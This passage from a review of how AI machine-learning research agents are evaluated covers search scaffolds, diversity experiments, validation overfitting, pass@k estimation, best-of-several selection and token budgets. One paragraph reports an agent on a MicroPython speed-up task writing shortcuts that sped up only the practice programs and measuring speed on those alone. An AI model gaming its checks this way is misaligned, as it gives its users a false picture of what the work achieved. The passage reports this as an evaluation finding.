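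One was Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which balances building on good programs against trying neglected ones. In its standard form, it picks the node *v* with the highest value of

*Q*(*v*) + *c* √(ln *N*(parent) / *N*(*v*))

where *Q*(*v*) is the average score found from that node onwards, *N* counts visits and *c* sets how much the search explores. In the invented run, the second term for program 1 would keep growing while the search worked elsewhere, until the search eventually returned to it.

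The other was evolutionary search, which keeps a population of programs and picks parents at random, favouring those with better scores. It can also use an operator called Crossover, which prompts the model to combine two programs into one.

With AIDE's operators, neither rule gave a statistically significant improvement over greedy search. Toledo and colleagues concluded that the operators were the bottleneck. This makes sense because a search rule can only choose among the programs the model writes. If Improve keeps producing minor variations, the choice of which program to give it makes little difference.

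They then wrote a new set of operators, called AIRA, with three main changes. First, the prompts ask for simple programs at first and more elaborate ones later. Second, AIRA changes which earlier attempts the model sees. AIDE gives the model a summary of every earlier attempt, but AIRA's Draft and Improve prompts include only attempts made from the same parent, to encourage the model to try something different. AIRA's Debug prompt includes the whole chain of earlier repairs, so that the model doesn't undo a fix and then redo it. Third, the prompts tell reasoning models to think at length before answering.

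The best pairing, the new operators with MCTS, raised the medal rate from 39.6% to 47.7%. Most of that gain probably came from the operators. In a follow-up, the same group at Meta ran the AIRA operators with DeepSeek R1 on the same 22 competitions, ten times each (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025, *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*). The medal rate was 45.5% with greedy search and 47.0% with MCTS. That difference is about three medals in 220 attempts, which could easily be luck.

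The AIRA prompts roughly doubled the number of tokens the model wrote, so some of the operators' gain may come from extra thinking rather than better instructions. The surrounding software and hardware also had a large effect. When Toledo and colleagues ran AIDE in their own software environment, its medal rate was 10.68 points higher than Chan and colleagues had reported, a bigger difference than the 8.1 points gained by the best new pairing. Chan and colleagues had used a much weaker GPU, which may explain part of the difference. A later version of the environment raised the best agents' medal rate to 55%.

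Elaborate search may also need more attempts than these agents can make. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an agent running one experiment at a time can evaluate only about 1 to 20 programs a day on compute-heavy tasks. After five drafts and a few repairs, the agent may have few attempts left in which a more elaborate search rule could help.

Work on other tasks suggests the best search rule depends on the task. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six agents on 18 ML research tasks and found that a simple greedy agent nearly matched the best tree-search agent, with both well ahead of the other four. Greedy search tended to do better where improvements were plentiful, and broader search where they were rare. An agent that started narrow and broadened its search when progress stalled beat all six. That agent's success fits the idea behind MCTS, but the strength of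 greedy search where improvements are plentiful also explains why MCTS might add little on competitions where almost any sensible change helps.

### Does it help to try different ideas?

Several of the AIRA changes push the model towards different ideas, so Audran-Reiss and colleagues tested whether diversity itself improves results. They collected 11,000 runs by six models in two scaffolds on all 75 MLE-bench competitions, which took 264,000 GPU hours. They recorded the types of model that each agent planned to train in its first five or so drafts, such as decision trees or image networks, and measured diversity with Shannon entropy:

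*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the share of drafts that use type *i*. An agent that always picks the same type scores 0, and one that spreads its drafts evenly over eight types scores 3.

The scaffold clearly affected how diverse the agents' drafts were. With OpenAI's o3 in AIDE, two types of model accounted for 70% of the drafts on MLE-bench Lite. With o3 in the greedy AIRA scaffold, it took four types to account for 68%. Agents with more diverse drafts also tended to win more medals, with a correlation of 0.57. But the agents fell into two clusters, and the one with stronger language models also had more diverse drafts. A stronger language model might produce more varied ideas and also write better code, in which case the correlation would appear even if diversity had no effect on medals.

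To test for a causal effect, Audran-Reiss and colleagues changed only the prompts. They used DeepSeek R1 on the 22 Lite competitions, again with ten runs each. For the low-diversity agents, they removed the request for varied approaches and the cue about complexity, and told R1 to propose ideas similar to its earlier ones. The share of tasks on which an agent tried at most two types of model rose from 40% to 70%. The medal rate fell from 45.5% to 38.6% with greedy search and from 47.0% to 38.6% with MCTS.

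About half of that fall came from two competitions that involve converting written text into its spoken form. The low-diversity agents repeatedly tried to train the same language model, T5, and ran out of time. The ordinary agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other ideas to try. Elo ratings, which are based on head-to-head results, also suggest that the effect was concentrated in a few tasks. With greedy search, the low-diversity agent was rated only 6 points below the ordinary one, which means the ordinary agent would be expected to win about 51% of match-ups. With MCTS, the gap was 35 points, which gives an expected win rate of about 55%.

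The experiment is good evidence that forcing a model to repeat itself hurts performance, but weaker evidence that making an ordinary agent more diverse would help, which it didn't test. The low-diversity prompts also removed the complexity cue, which may affect performance for reasons unrelated to diversity. And if diversity mostly protects an agent from ideas it can't implement, the benefit could shrink as models get better at coding. Audran-Reiss and colleagues instead expect ideas to matter more as coding improves, because agents will be able to explore more of them successfully, but this is a hypothesis.

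Evidence from other tests on whether diversity helps is mixed. The original, eight-task version of *FML-bench* (2025) found that diversity was associated with better performance, but the larger 2026 study found no significant association and instead linked success to settling on a direction early. *InnoGym* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that some agents came up with novel approaches but gained little from them because their implementations weren't robust. In *MLRC-Bench* (2025), giving agents extra ideas from people or another AI system did not consistently raise their scores. So different ideas seem to help mainly when the agent can carry them out.

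### Retrieval and predicted experiments

Searching the web can also help a scaffold produce better programs. *MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a scaffold that searches for models suited to the task and uses them to write its first program. The search is meant to counter language models' tendency to use familiar but outdated methods. The scaffold then runs ablations, altering one block of code at a time to find which blocks affect the score, and concentrates on those. If data preparation matters far more than the choice of classifier, for example, it tries many ways of preparing the data before changing anything else. Finally, it combines several solutions into an ensemble.

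Nam and colleagues report medals in 64% of the MLE-bench Lite competitions, well above the best alternative in their comparison. Their 16-point lead over the 47.7% reported by Toledo and colleagues doesn't measure the effect of retrieval or refinement, because Toledo and colleagues allowed internet access only for downloading software and pretrained models. Web search is also an affordance, not just a scaffold component. These competitions finished years ago and successful contestants often publish their methods, so a search for effective models could turn up advice about the task being tested.

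Running experiments takes most of an agent's time, so another approach is to predict their results. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small, 4-billion-parameter language model to read a program and a description of the data and predict the program's printed output, including error messages and the validation score. They added this model to AIDE. At each step, the agent writes four candidate programs and uses their predicted outputs to choose one or combine several. It runs the resulting program if the prediction is uncertain or if the program has the best predicted score so far. Otherwise, it uses the prediction in place of a real result.

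On programs it had not seen, the predictor's output matched the real output 77.9% of the time. Ko and colleagues also prompted much larger models to do the same job, and the best of them matched 41.1% of the time. The predictor's estimate of the validation score came within 5% of the real score for 78.1% of programs. Guessing a typical result for the competition came that close for 55.2%, because many programs for the same competition score about the same.

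Ko and colleagues tried five ways of using the predictions, and all five did better on average than AIDE without the predictions. The best raised the average leaderboard percentile by 22.1% in relative terms. Each average comes from 17 competitions with three runs each, so the ranking of the five methods is uncertain.

A bigger limitation is that the predictor learned from nearly 500,000 earlier programs written for the same 17 competitions as the new programs it was tested on. An evaluator facing a new task would have no such records, so the result shows what a scaffold can gain from long experience with a task, but not how well the predictor would work on other tasks.

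### Why some of the gain disappears on the hidden test

All of these searches rely on the validation score, which is only an estimate of how good a program is. One can think of it as

validation score = true quality + error

where the error may be positive or negative. By submitting the program with the highest validation score, the agent favours programs whose errors happen to be positive. In the invented run, program 6 won partly because its validation score was three points too high. A longer search gives the agent more chances to find a program like this, so the best validation score tends to rise faster than the hidden test score. (The next section covers the mathematics of taking the best of many attempts.)

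In AIDE, each program calculates its own score, so bugs as well as luck can inflate it. For instance, a bad program can score very well if information about the validation answers leaks into training. Programs may also split the data differently, and one can win because its split was easier. *ScienceFlow* (2026), which reviews these scaffolds, notes that MLE-STAR includes a check for leaks.

Toledo and colleagues measured the loss from selecting programs by validation score. They instead chose the program with the best hidden test score from each finished search, which would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the search rule. The agents had therefore written medal-winning programs that they didn't submit, and the loss was at least as large as the 8.1 points gained from the new operators and search rule.

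The 9 to 13 points are best read as an upper limit on what a better selection rule could add to these searches. No realistic agent could recover all of them, because the hidden test score also contains some luck, and choosing the highest score after the fact benefits from that luck.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later tested why the loss occurs. Their scaffold splits the labelled data once. The agent trains on 80% of it, a separate program uses 10% to score each attempt during the search, and the last 10% is used to choose which attempt to submit. The agent never sees the labels in either 10% set and cannot report its own score. This leaves less data for training, but every attempt is scored on the same data, and the final choice is based on data not used in the search.

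With this change, agents kept improving as they searched longer. Their average percentile on 30 MLE-bench competitions rose from 81.5% after 24 hours to 83.1% after 72. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the overfitting in earlier work came from noisy evaluation, not from agents memorising their data. If they are right, evaluators can avoid overfitting by scoring programs more reliably instead of cutting searches short.

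The finding also complicates the earlier result that MCTS and evolutionary search failed to beat greedy search. Hambardzumyan and colleagues say that noise confounds that comparison. If the scores that guide a search are noisy, even a good search rule will often lead to the wrong program, and its advantage may not show. AIDE's operators may still have been a bottleneck, but better search rules might have helped more if the scores had been more reliable.

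### How much is due to prompting?

The diversity experiment gives the clearest estimate of the effect of prompts separate from that of search. Changing only the prompts moved the medal rate by about 7 to 8 points, while switching from greedy search to MCTS with the same prompts moved it by 1.5 points. But the low-diversity prompts were deliberately unhelpful, so the experiment doesn't show how much a good prompt improves on an ordinary one.

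It is harder to say how much AIDE owes to prompts written for Kaggle-style work. Its prompts ask for a single program that trains a model and saves predictions, and they include a preview of the data, which suits MLE-bench well. MLAB and OpenHands had neither this tailoring nor AIDE's search, so either difference could explain their low scores with GPT-4o. AIDE also did well on RE-Bench, whose tasks aren't Kaggle competitions, which suggests that its advantage doesn't come only from Kaggle-specific prompts. It did worse on RE-Bench tasks that had large codebases or needed improvements that took several steps, which don't suit a prompt asking for one change to one file.

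Detailed prompts may even hold newer models back. Hambardzumyan and colleagues replaced the fixed operators with ReAct agents that choose whether to inspect the data, run a small trial or fix an error, without further guidance. They report that these agents performed better and found strong solutions sooner. Their full scaffold reached 81.5% in 24 hours, compared with 72.7% for the strongest earlier agent, but it used eight GPUs and Google's Gemini 3 models, so the 8.8-point lead does not isolate the effect of the new operators.

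Much of this evidence comes from one group at Meta, whose three studies share authors, software and a benchmark. The two studies that varied operators, search rules and diversity relied mainly on DeepSeek R1, a model from early 2025. The large effects of selection noise and of AIDE's software environment are probably not specific to R1. MCTS could help more with a model that writes better improvements, because the search rule would have more to choose from.

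## What do repeated attempts add?

An evaluator can also raise a score without changing the scaffold by running the agent several times and counting only the best result. In 2024, Chan and colleagues doubled o1-preview's medal rate on MLE-bench this way, from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight, using the AIDE scaffold. Such a gain reflects the agent's ability only if the agent could have picked the best attempt itself.

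### Estimating pass@k

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to make *k* attempts at each task and check whether any succeeds. But this gives a single yes or no for each task, so it depends heavily on luck. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced what is now the standard method. The evaluator runs the agent *n* times on a task, where *n* is at least *k*, counts the *c* successes and computes

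pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only failures. The benchmark's score is the average of this figure over all tasks.

Suppose an agent wins a medal in 3 of 16 runs at one competition. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight of those runs, and 1,287 of them contain no medal, so pass@8 is 90%. A simpler formula uses the success rate, 3/16, and gives 1 − (13/16)⁸, or 81%. This formula can count the same failed run more than once, and its estimates are too low on average.

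The standard formula assumes that the runs are independent, and *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) adds that *n* should be reasonably large relative to *k*. When *k* equals *n*, the estimate for each task can only be 0 or 1. The MLE-bench curves therefore stop at half the number of runs, which is eight of 16 for o1-preview. Walder and Karkhanis (2025) prove in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* that an evaluator with only three runs can't estimate pass@8 without bias.

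### Why eight attempts did not give 77%

If o1-preview had had a 16.9% chance of a medal in every competition, eight independent attempts would have produced at least one medal in about 77% of competitions (1 − (1 − 0.169)⁸). The measured figure was 34.1%, so the chance must have been much higher in some competitions than in others.

This follows from how the average works. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) describes a benchmark's pass@k as the average of separate curves, one for each problem:

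pass@*k* = average of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)*ᵏ*

where *pᵢ* is the chance of solving problem *i* in one attempt. Extra attempts add almost nothing where *pᵢ* is close to 0 or 1. They add most in between, where an agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

The two measured figures would fit very different patterns of chances across the competitions. An agent could have a 49% chance of a medal in about a third of them and no chance in the rest, or it could always win a medal in 14% of them and have a 3% chance in each of the others. With 100 attempts, the first agent would win medals in only 34% of competitions, while the second would reach about 97%. Extrapolating from eight attempts to 100 is therefore very risky.

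GPT-4o showed the same pattern. With the AIDE scaffold, its medal rate rose from 8.7% with one attempt to 17.0% with six. If each attempt had an independent 8.7% chance of a medal in every competition, six attempts would have given about 42%. Six attempts with GPT-4o matched one attempt with o1-preview, provided that someone could tell which of the six to keep.

### The best of several continuous scores

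RE-Bench gives a continuous score instead of a pass or a medal, so its counterpart of pass@k is score@k, the expected best score from *k* attempts. An evaluator can estimate this from *n* runs by sorting their scores from the lowest, *s*₁, to the highest, *sₙ*, and computing

score@*k* = Σ [C(*i* − 1, *k* − 1) / C(*n*, *k*)] *sᵢ*, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

The term in brackets is the chance that *sᵢ* is the highest score in a random group of *k* runs. Walder and Karkhanis prove that the estimate is unbiased, and *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the measure equals pass@k when every score is 0 or 1.

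If four runs score 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, their average is 0.3. For *k* = 2, the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, so the expected best of two is about 0.53, and the 0.9 run contributes 0.45 of that. Estimates for large *k* can therefore depend on one or two exceptional runs, which is a concern for RE-Bench because its scores are uneven.

When scores vary between attempts, the expected best score is higher than the average, whatever the cause of the variation. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) gives a short proof and treats the difference as a bias in reporting the best of several noisy estimates. The best run may be a better piece of work if the variation comes from the agent trying different ideas, but if it comes from noise in the grading, that run scored highest only by luck.

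### Who picks the best attempt?

Pass@k is the result an agent would get if it could choose among its k attempts after seeing the hidden test results. In real work, the agent or its scaffold must choose using only the information available during the run.

In 2021, Chen and colleagues tested Codex-S, an early code-writing model, on 164 short programming problems. A single program passed the tests 37.7% of the time. When the model wrote 100 programs for each problem, at least one passed for 77.5% of the problems. Submitting only the program whose tokens had the highest average log-probability according to the model raised the pass rate to 44.5%, about a sixth of the gain from counting a problem as solved if any of the 100 programs passed.

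Visible test cases can help agents choose better among their attempts. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) ran 14 recent models eight times each on 26 engineering tasks, six of them in ML. Agents can test their work on some cases, but hidden cases determine the final score. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100 is the estimated attainable score. Choosing the best of eight attempts in hindsight raised the scores of the seven strongest models by 13.7 to 18.3 points.

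To find out how much of the gain was achievable without hindsight, they chose the attempt with the highest score on the visible cases, which was possible for 21 tasks. On average, the chosen attempt scored 6.4 points more than a random one, about half of the 12.2 points gained with hindsight. The table gives the average for all 21 tasks and for six of them.

| Task | Random attempt | Best visible score | Best in hindsight | Share of gain recovered |
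|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a fast attention kernel | 34.0 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 100% |
| Train a language model to solve chess puzzles | 25.5 | 35.0 | 35.2 | 99% |
| Extend a language model's context window | 32.5 | 41.2 | 43.8 | 77% |
| Speed up the MicroPython interpreter | 21.8 | 24.3 | 34.5 | 19% |
| Compress a database's history of changes | 19.4 | 20.2 | 30.7 | 7% |
| Detect faults in unfamiliar machines | 33.1 | 33.1 | 43.9 | 0% |
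| All 21 tasks | 25.8 | 32.2 | 38.0 | 52% |

For the attention kernel and the chess puzzles, the hidden cases resembled the visible ones, and choosing the attempt with the best visible score worked nearly as well as choosing the best attempt in hindsight. On the fault-detection task, every attempt had a perfect visible score, so the score was no help in choosing between them. On the software tasks, one attempt in seven passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden cases.

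Even the 52% may be slightly too high, because on some tasks the agent couldn't have computed the visible score itself. Cole and colleagues also had each model read the logs of its own runs and forecast their hidden scores. Choosing attempts by these forecasts recovered 41% of the gain from choosing with hindsight, compared with 50% when choosing among the same attempts by visible score.

MLE-bench's 34.1% is a hindsight figure, since it counts a success if any of the eight attempts earned a medal from the hidden grader. AIDE is less reliable at choosing its best solution. When Chan and colleagues let GPT-4o run for 100 hours and graded the solution AIDE currently rated best every hour, the number of medals sometimes fell, because AIDE had replaced a medal-winning solution with a worse one. If AIDE could recover half of the gain from hindsight, o1-preview's medal rate with eight attempts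 would be about 26%. That is a rough guess, because the share AIDE recovers could be quite different on Kaggle competitions.

Scores can benefit from hindsight even when a table doesn't mention pass@k. The 2025 version of *FML-bench* gave each agent three rounds and kept the one with the best test-set score. The agents could not have made that choice themselves, so the published scores are somewhat higher than a typical round would give.

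### Many short attempts or one long one?

An evaluator with eight hours of agent time per task can run sixteen 30-minute attempts, four two-hour attempts or one eight-hour attempt. RE-Bench, which tested agents built on 2024 models, compared options like these. According to Cole and colleagues, some agents did best with many 30-minute attempts and others with fewer two-hour attempts. RE-Bench's comparison with human experts therefore depends partly on how the evaluators divided the agents' time.

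Joel Becker of METR, writing as joelbkr, discusses these results in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* (2026). A single attempt on RE-Bench typically plateaued, while the best score from many attempts kept rising. Because agents can usually see their scores on RE-Bench, a scaffold could achieve this gain without hindsight by running short attempts one after another and keeping the highest-scoring solution.

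Restarting helps most when an agent tends to get stuck early. For example, an agent might find a workable approach within 30 minutes in 30% of attempts and otherwise never recover. One four-hour attempt would then succeed 30% of the time, while at least one of eight half-hour attempts would succeed about 94% of the time (1 − 0.7⁸). But if the task required a three-hour training run, all eight short attempts would fail.

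In a randomised test on five of their tasks, Cole and colleagues compared one full-length run with two half-length runs. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol either one attempt with the full time limit or two with half the limit, keeping the half-length attempt with the better visible score. They repeated each arrangement 48 times for each model on each task. The single long run scored 5.7 points higher (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 7.2). Halving the time lowered scores by 9.7 points, and choosing between the two attempts recovered only 4.0. Even always choosing the attempt that turned out better would have left the short runs 3.4 points behind.

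The long run scored 13 points higher on the task of extending a language model's context window, where a shorter limit leaves less time for training. The two approaches tied on two other tasks, arranging a program's functions in memory and filling cloud gaps in satellite images. On both, picking the short attempt that turned out better would have beaten the long run by two or three points, so a more reliable way of choosing might have made splitting worthwhile. On the satellite task, choosing by the visible score found the truly better attempt only about half the time, no better than chance.

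If scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the better of two attempts is on average 0.56σ above the mean. With a selector that always picks the better attempt, splitting the time into two half-length attempts is therefore worthwhile only if halving the time lowers the mean score by less than 0.56σ. An imperfect selector lowers this threshold.

Cole and colleagues didn't test more than two attempts per budget, so many very short attempts could still help. Their result may differ from RE-Bench's partly because agents in 2026 can make better use of long runs, and so lose more when a run is cut short. The tasks also differ, so this explanation is uncertain.

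Evaluators also can't always use an agent's score partway through a long attempt to estimate how it would do in a shorter one. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) gave an ML engineering agent several time limits, with almost identical prompts apart from the stated limit and reminders of the time left. The agent's performance at the same hour varied significantly with its time limit. But on two of Cole and colleagues' tasks, half-length runs finished with about the same score that full-length runs had at their midpoint.

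### When attempts repeat the same mistake

Separate runs use the same model, scaffold and prompt, so they can also fail for the same reason. If an agent misunderstands a task in the same way every time, each further attempt has almost no chance of success. On six of the 26 tasks in OWE-Bench, none of the eight attempts by Inkling, the lowest-scoring model, improved on the starting solution. The strongest models beat the starting solution at least once on every task.

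Choosing the best of several attempts can also fail when the attempts share a mistake. On the MicroPython task, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote shortcuts that sped up individual practice programs instead of the interpreter, and measured speed only on those programs. Running more attempts and choosing the fastest on those programs would favour this kind of shortcut. On three tasks of reconstructing mechanical parts, choosing among Gemini 4 Argon's attempts by visible score worked no better than choosing at random.

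More varied attempts are less likely to repeat an error, but variety can make each attempt less reliable. Chen and colleagues found this when they changed the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. For one small model, a temperature of 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 was best for 100. An evaluator who tunes the settings for one attempt and then runs many may therefore underestimate what the model can achieve with repeated attempts.

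Training involves a similar trade-off. Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model, on mathematics problems. The version trained to succeed on a single attempt solved 22.2% of test problems with one attempt and 42.6% with sixteen. A version trained to succeed at least once in eight attempts solved slightly fewer with one attempt (20.7%) but more with sixteen (48.4%). Both experiments used short problems, so the effect could be much larger or smaller on day-long ML tasks.

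### Would more labour make scores much higher?

Becker argues that many benchmarks understate what AI systems can do because evaluators don't let them use "adequate" labour. By this he means letting an agent use tokens until its performance stops improving or, if cost matters, until it has cost more than a human would for the same task. On RE-Bench, scores kept rising as he and his colleagues collected more data, although they had expected the gains from extra attempts to flatten quickly with models such as o1-preview.

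Becker expects the same on other tests. WeirdML's developer thinks each of its 19 unusual ML tasks would take a person a few hours, or hundreds of dollars of labour. Agents spend at most a few dollars per run. In PaperBench's human comparison, people with ML doctorates scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. The early 2025 agents stopped improving after a few hours, and Becker expects 2026 agents to make better use of extra time. On PostTrainBench, agents have ten hours to improve a language model through further training, but several stop after about two to four hours.

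The argument is most convincing for tests like RE-Bench, where the agent can see a trustworthy score and keep its best result. It also fits the attention-kernel and chess tasks in OWE-Bench. It is a weaker case for more attempts on PaperBench, because the agent never sees the grading rubric and can't easily tell which of several replications is best. A longer attempt could still help by letting the agent replicate more of the paper.

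On PostTrainBench, the agents had more time than they used. Longer runs tended to score higher, but agents might simply continue for longer when a run is going well. Cole and colleagues provide better evidence that the time limit itself matters. When they told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours instead of four to design an aircraft, its score rose by 14.3 points, even though most of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours. The 2026 version of *FML-bench* found no significant association between compute cost and final performance, but it compared different agents rather than giving one agent a larger budget.

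A reader of Becker's post objected that the returns to best-of-k are logarithmic at best, so each doubling of the number of attempts adds no more than the last. With normally distributed scores, each doubling adds less than the last. The best of eight attempts is on average about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is about 2.5 above. Going from eight to 100 attempts costs more than twelve times as much and adds about 1.1 standard deviations, even if the best one is always selected. Returns can be better when most attempts fail and a few are exceptional, as on RE-Bench.

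Becker's human-cost limit would allow perhaps a hundred attempts per task on a test like WeirdML, where a run costs a few dollars, but far fewer on OWE-Bench, where a single attempt with GPT-6 Astra costs about $235, not counting hardware.

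## How far do scores rise with a larger token or time budget?

An evaluator can let each attempt run for longer instead of running more attempts. The agent then has more chances to test its work, fix mistakes and try another approach. Some scores are still rising when the budget runs out, while others level off long before that, and an evaluator can't tell which has happened from a score measured at only one budget.

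### Reading a budget curve

A budget curve shows how the score grows as runs use more tokens. At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, build the curve from individual runs. If run *i* ends with the score *sᵢ* and first reaches it after *κᵢ* tokens, its score at a budget of *t* tokens is

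*Sᵢ*(*t*) = *sᵢ* if *κᵢ* ≤ *t*, and 0 otherwise

The curve is the average of *Sᵢ*(*t*) over all runs. Suppose four of five runs solve a task, after 1, 3, 8 and 20 million tokens. The curve is then at 40% for a budget of 5 million tokens, 60% for 10 million and 80% for 20 million. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would report 60% and count the fourth run as a failure, even though it would have solved the task with 20 million.

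*TML-Bench* (2026) applies its limits even more strictly. It gives agents 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds for ML tasks on tabular data, and a run that goes over time counts as a timeout even if the agent has already saved a submission.

To tell a plateau from a curve that the cap has cut off, McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast the score *y* is rising when it reaches the cap:

*g* = [*y*(cap) − *y*(cap / 2)] / log₁₀ 2

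The measure *g* converts the score gain from the last doubling of the budget into points per tenfold increase. A curve counts as levelling off if *g* is below 1. A score that rises from 57% at 5 million tokens to 60% at 10 million has a *g* of about 10, so it is far from levelling off.

If many runs ended because they used up their budget, more tokens might have helped. In the AISI study, 34.5% of runs on TerminalBench without feedback used up their budget, but only 5.8% did on FrontierMath. Most of the other runs ended because a separate language model judged that the agent had submitted the same answer at least three times in a row. Some of those agents might eventually have tried a different answer, so a stopping rule can also make scores level off as the budget grows.

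Using an agent's score partway through a longer run to estimate its score under a smaller budget can also mislead, because agents may work differently under a different time limit (see the previous section).

### Working past the context window

A long run can fill the model's context window well before it uses up the token budget. At each step, the scaffold resends the conversation so far to the model, and a cap on total tokens counts that text every time. One hundred steps that each send a 100,000-token history would use 10 million tokens.

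*Context compaction* lets a run continue after the conversation reaches a set length. The model writes a summary, and the scaffold replaces the earlier steps with it. McFadyen and colleagues set this length at 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest context window among their models. The agent may lose details that the summary leaves out.

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* tests the effect of this loss on ten MLE-bench competitions. GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, ran for 24 hours with either its full million-token window or compaction at 64,000 tokens. With the shorter limit, the scaffold compacted the history 9.5 times per run on average, removing about three quarters of it each time. The medal rate was 50.0%, compared with 57.5% for the full window. Each figure comes from 40 runs, so the difference is three medals and may be due to chance. With the shorter limit, the runs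 that won medals went through an average of 3.25 compactions before first reaching a medal, so agents could still make progress after losing much of their history.

Another approach is to start new conversations regularly. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that stores candidate solutions and test results outside the model. One agent reads a summary of the results and assigns experiments, which other agents run in parallel. Every assignment and every trial starts with a new conversation.

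### What larger budgets added in the AISI study

McFadyen and colleagues used results from seven benchmarks, none of which tests ML research, and 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026, from OpenAI's o3 to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Their main experiment ran six of these models, three from each developer, in the same ReAct scaffold on five benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software), FrontierMath (advanced mathematics problems), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and HealthBench (responses to medical conversations). They also used earlier results from two cybersecurity tests, a suite of 71 short challenges and a simulated corporate network attack called The Last Ones.

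The study combined larger token budgets, context compaction and repeated submissions. Agents could submit up to 999 answers per run. In the main experiment, each model attempted each task five times with oracle feedback and five times without it.

The table shows how much the average score rose as the budget increased beyond what other evaluators typically use. Where the typical budget is a range, the gain is measured from the top of that range. The last column is calculated from the others, as the gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget.

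| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

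TerminalBench's gain of 1.3 points is weak evidence of a plateau because the budget grew by only 37%. At that rate, a tenfold increase would add about nine points, more than on Humanity's Last Exam. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the cap. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench are more likely to have plateaued, although a different scaffold might have made better use of the extra tokens.

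The FrontierMath gain is uncertain because each of the 12 problems is worth 8.3 points. The problems are also public, so newer models may have seen some of them in training.

On the short cybersecurity challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview levelled off before 100 million tokens, probably for different reasons, since Sonnet 4.5 had made little progress and Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack.

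The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reported larger gains of about 25% on software engineering tasks and 22% on mathematical and academic tasks. Both figures come from AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which measures gains from a starting point of 1 million tokens. The study's much smaller software engineering gains are measured from 7.3 million and 16 million tokens, after much of the improvement had already happened.

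The 22% is probably also a relative increase. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average score rose by 11.9 percentage points between 64,000 and 5 million tokens, so it can't have risen by 22 points over part of that range.

For TerminalBench, 1 million tokens may be a more realistic starting point than 7.3 million. The larger figure corresponds to the benchmark's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, but the median limit is 15 minutes. Measuring from the longest limit therefore understates how much a larger budget would help on a typical task.

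### Why newer models gain more

McFadyen and colleagues split the improvement from older to newer models into reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs to do so.

Reach increased on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones. The newest model's fitted chance of being able to solve a task of average difficulty was 63 percentage points higher than the oldest model's on FrontierMath, 25 points higher on TerminalBench and 3.5 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability also improved on every benchmark except HealthBench.

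Efficiency improved less consistently. The newest models needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest on the cybersecurity challenges and about two-thirds as many on TerminalBench. Efficiency did not clearly change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

A small token budget can hide progress, because newer models can solve harder tasks but often need many tokens to do it. AISI estimated the longest cybersecurity tasks that models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Among models from the past year, the upward trend in task length was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

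### Repeated answers and shorter runs

Allowing more than one submission raised scores on all five main benchmarks, by between 6.4 points (FrontierMath) and 17.3 points (Humanity's Last Exam). A run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. When the agent gets no oracle feedback, this rule, like pass@k, gives it credit for a correct answer even if it can't tell which of its answers is correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in those runs, scores fell on most benchmarks.

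Oracle feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where further submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it. Feedback made no significant difference to eventual success on the other three benchmarks, but on TerminalBench agents made 90% of their gains within five submissions with feedback, compared with 14 without it.

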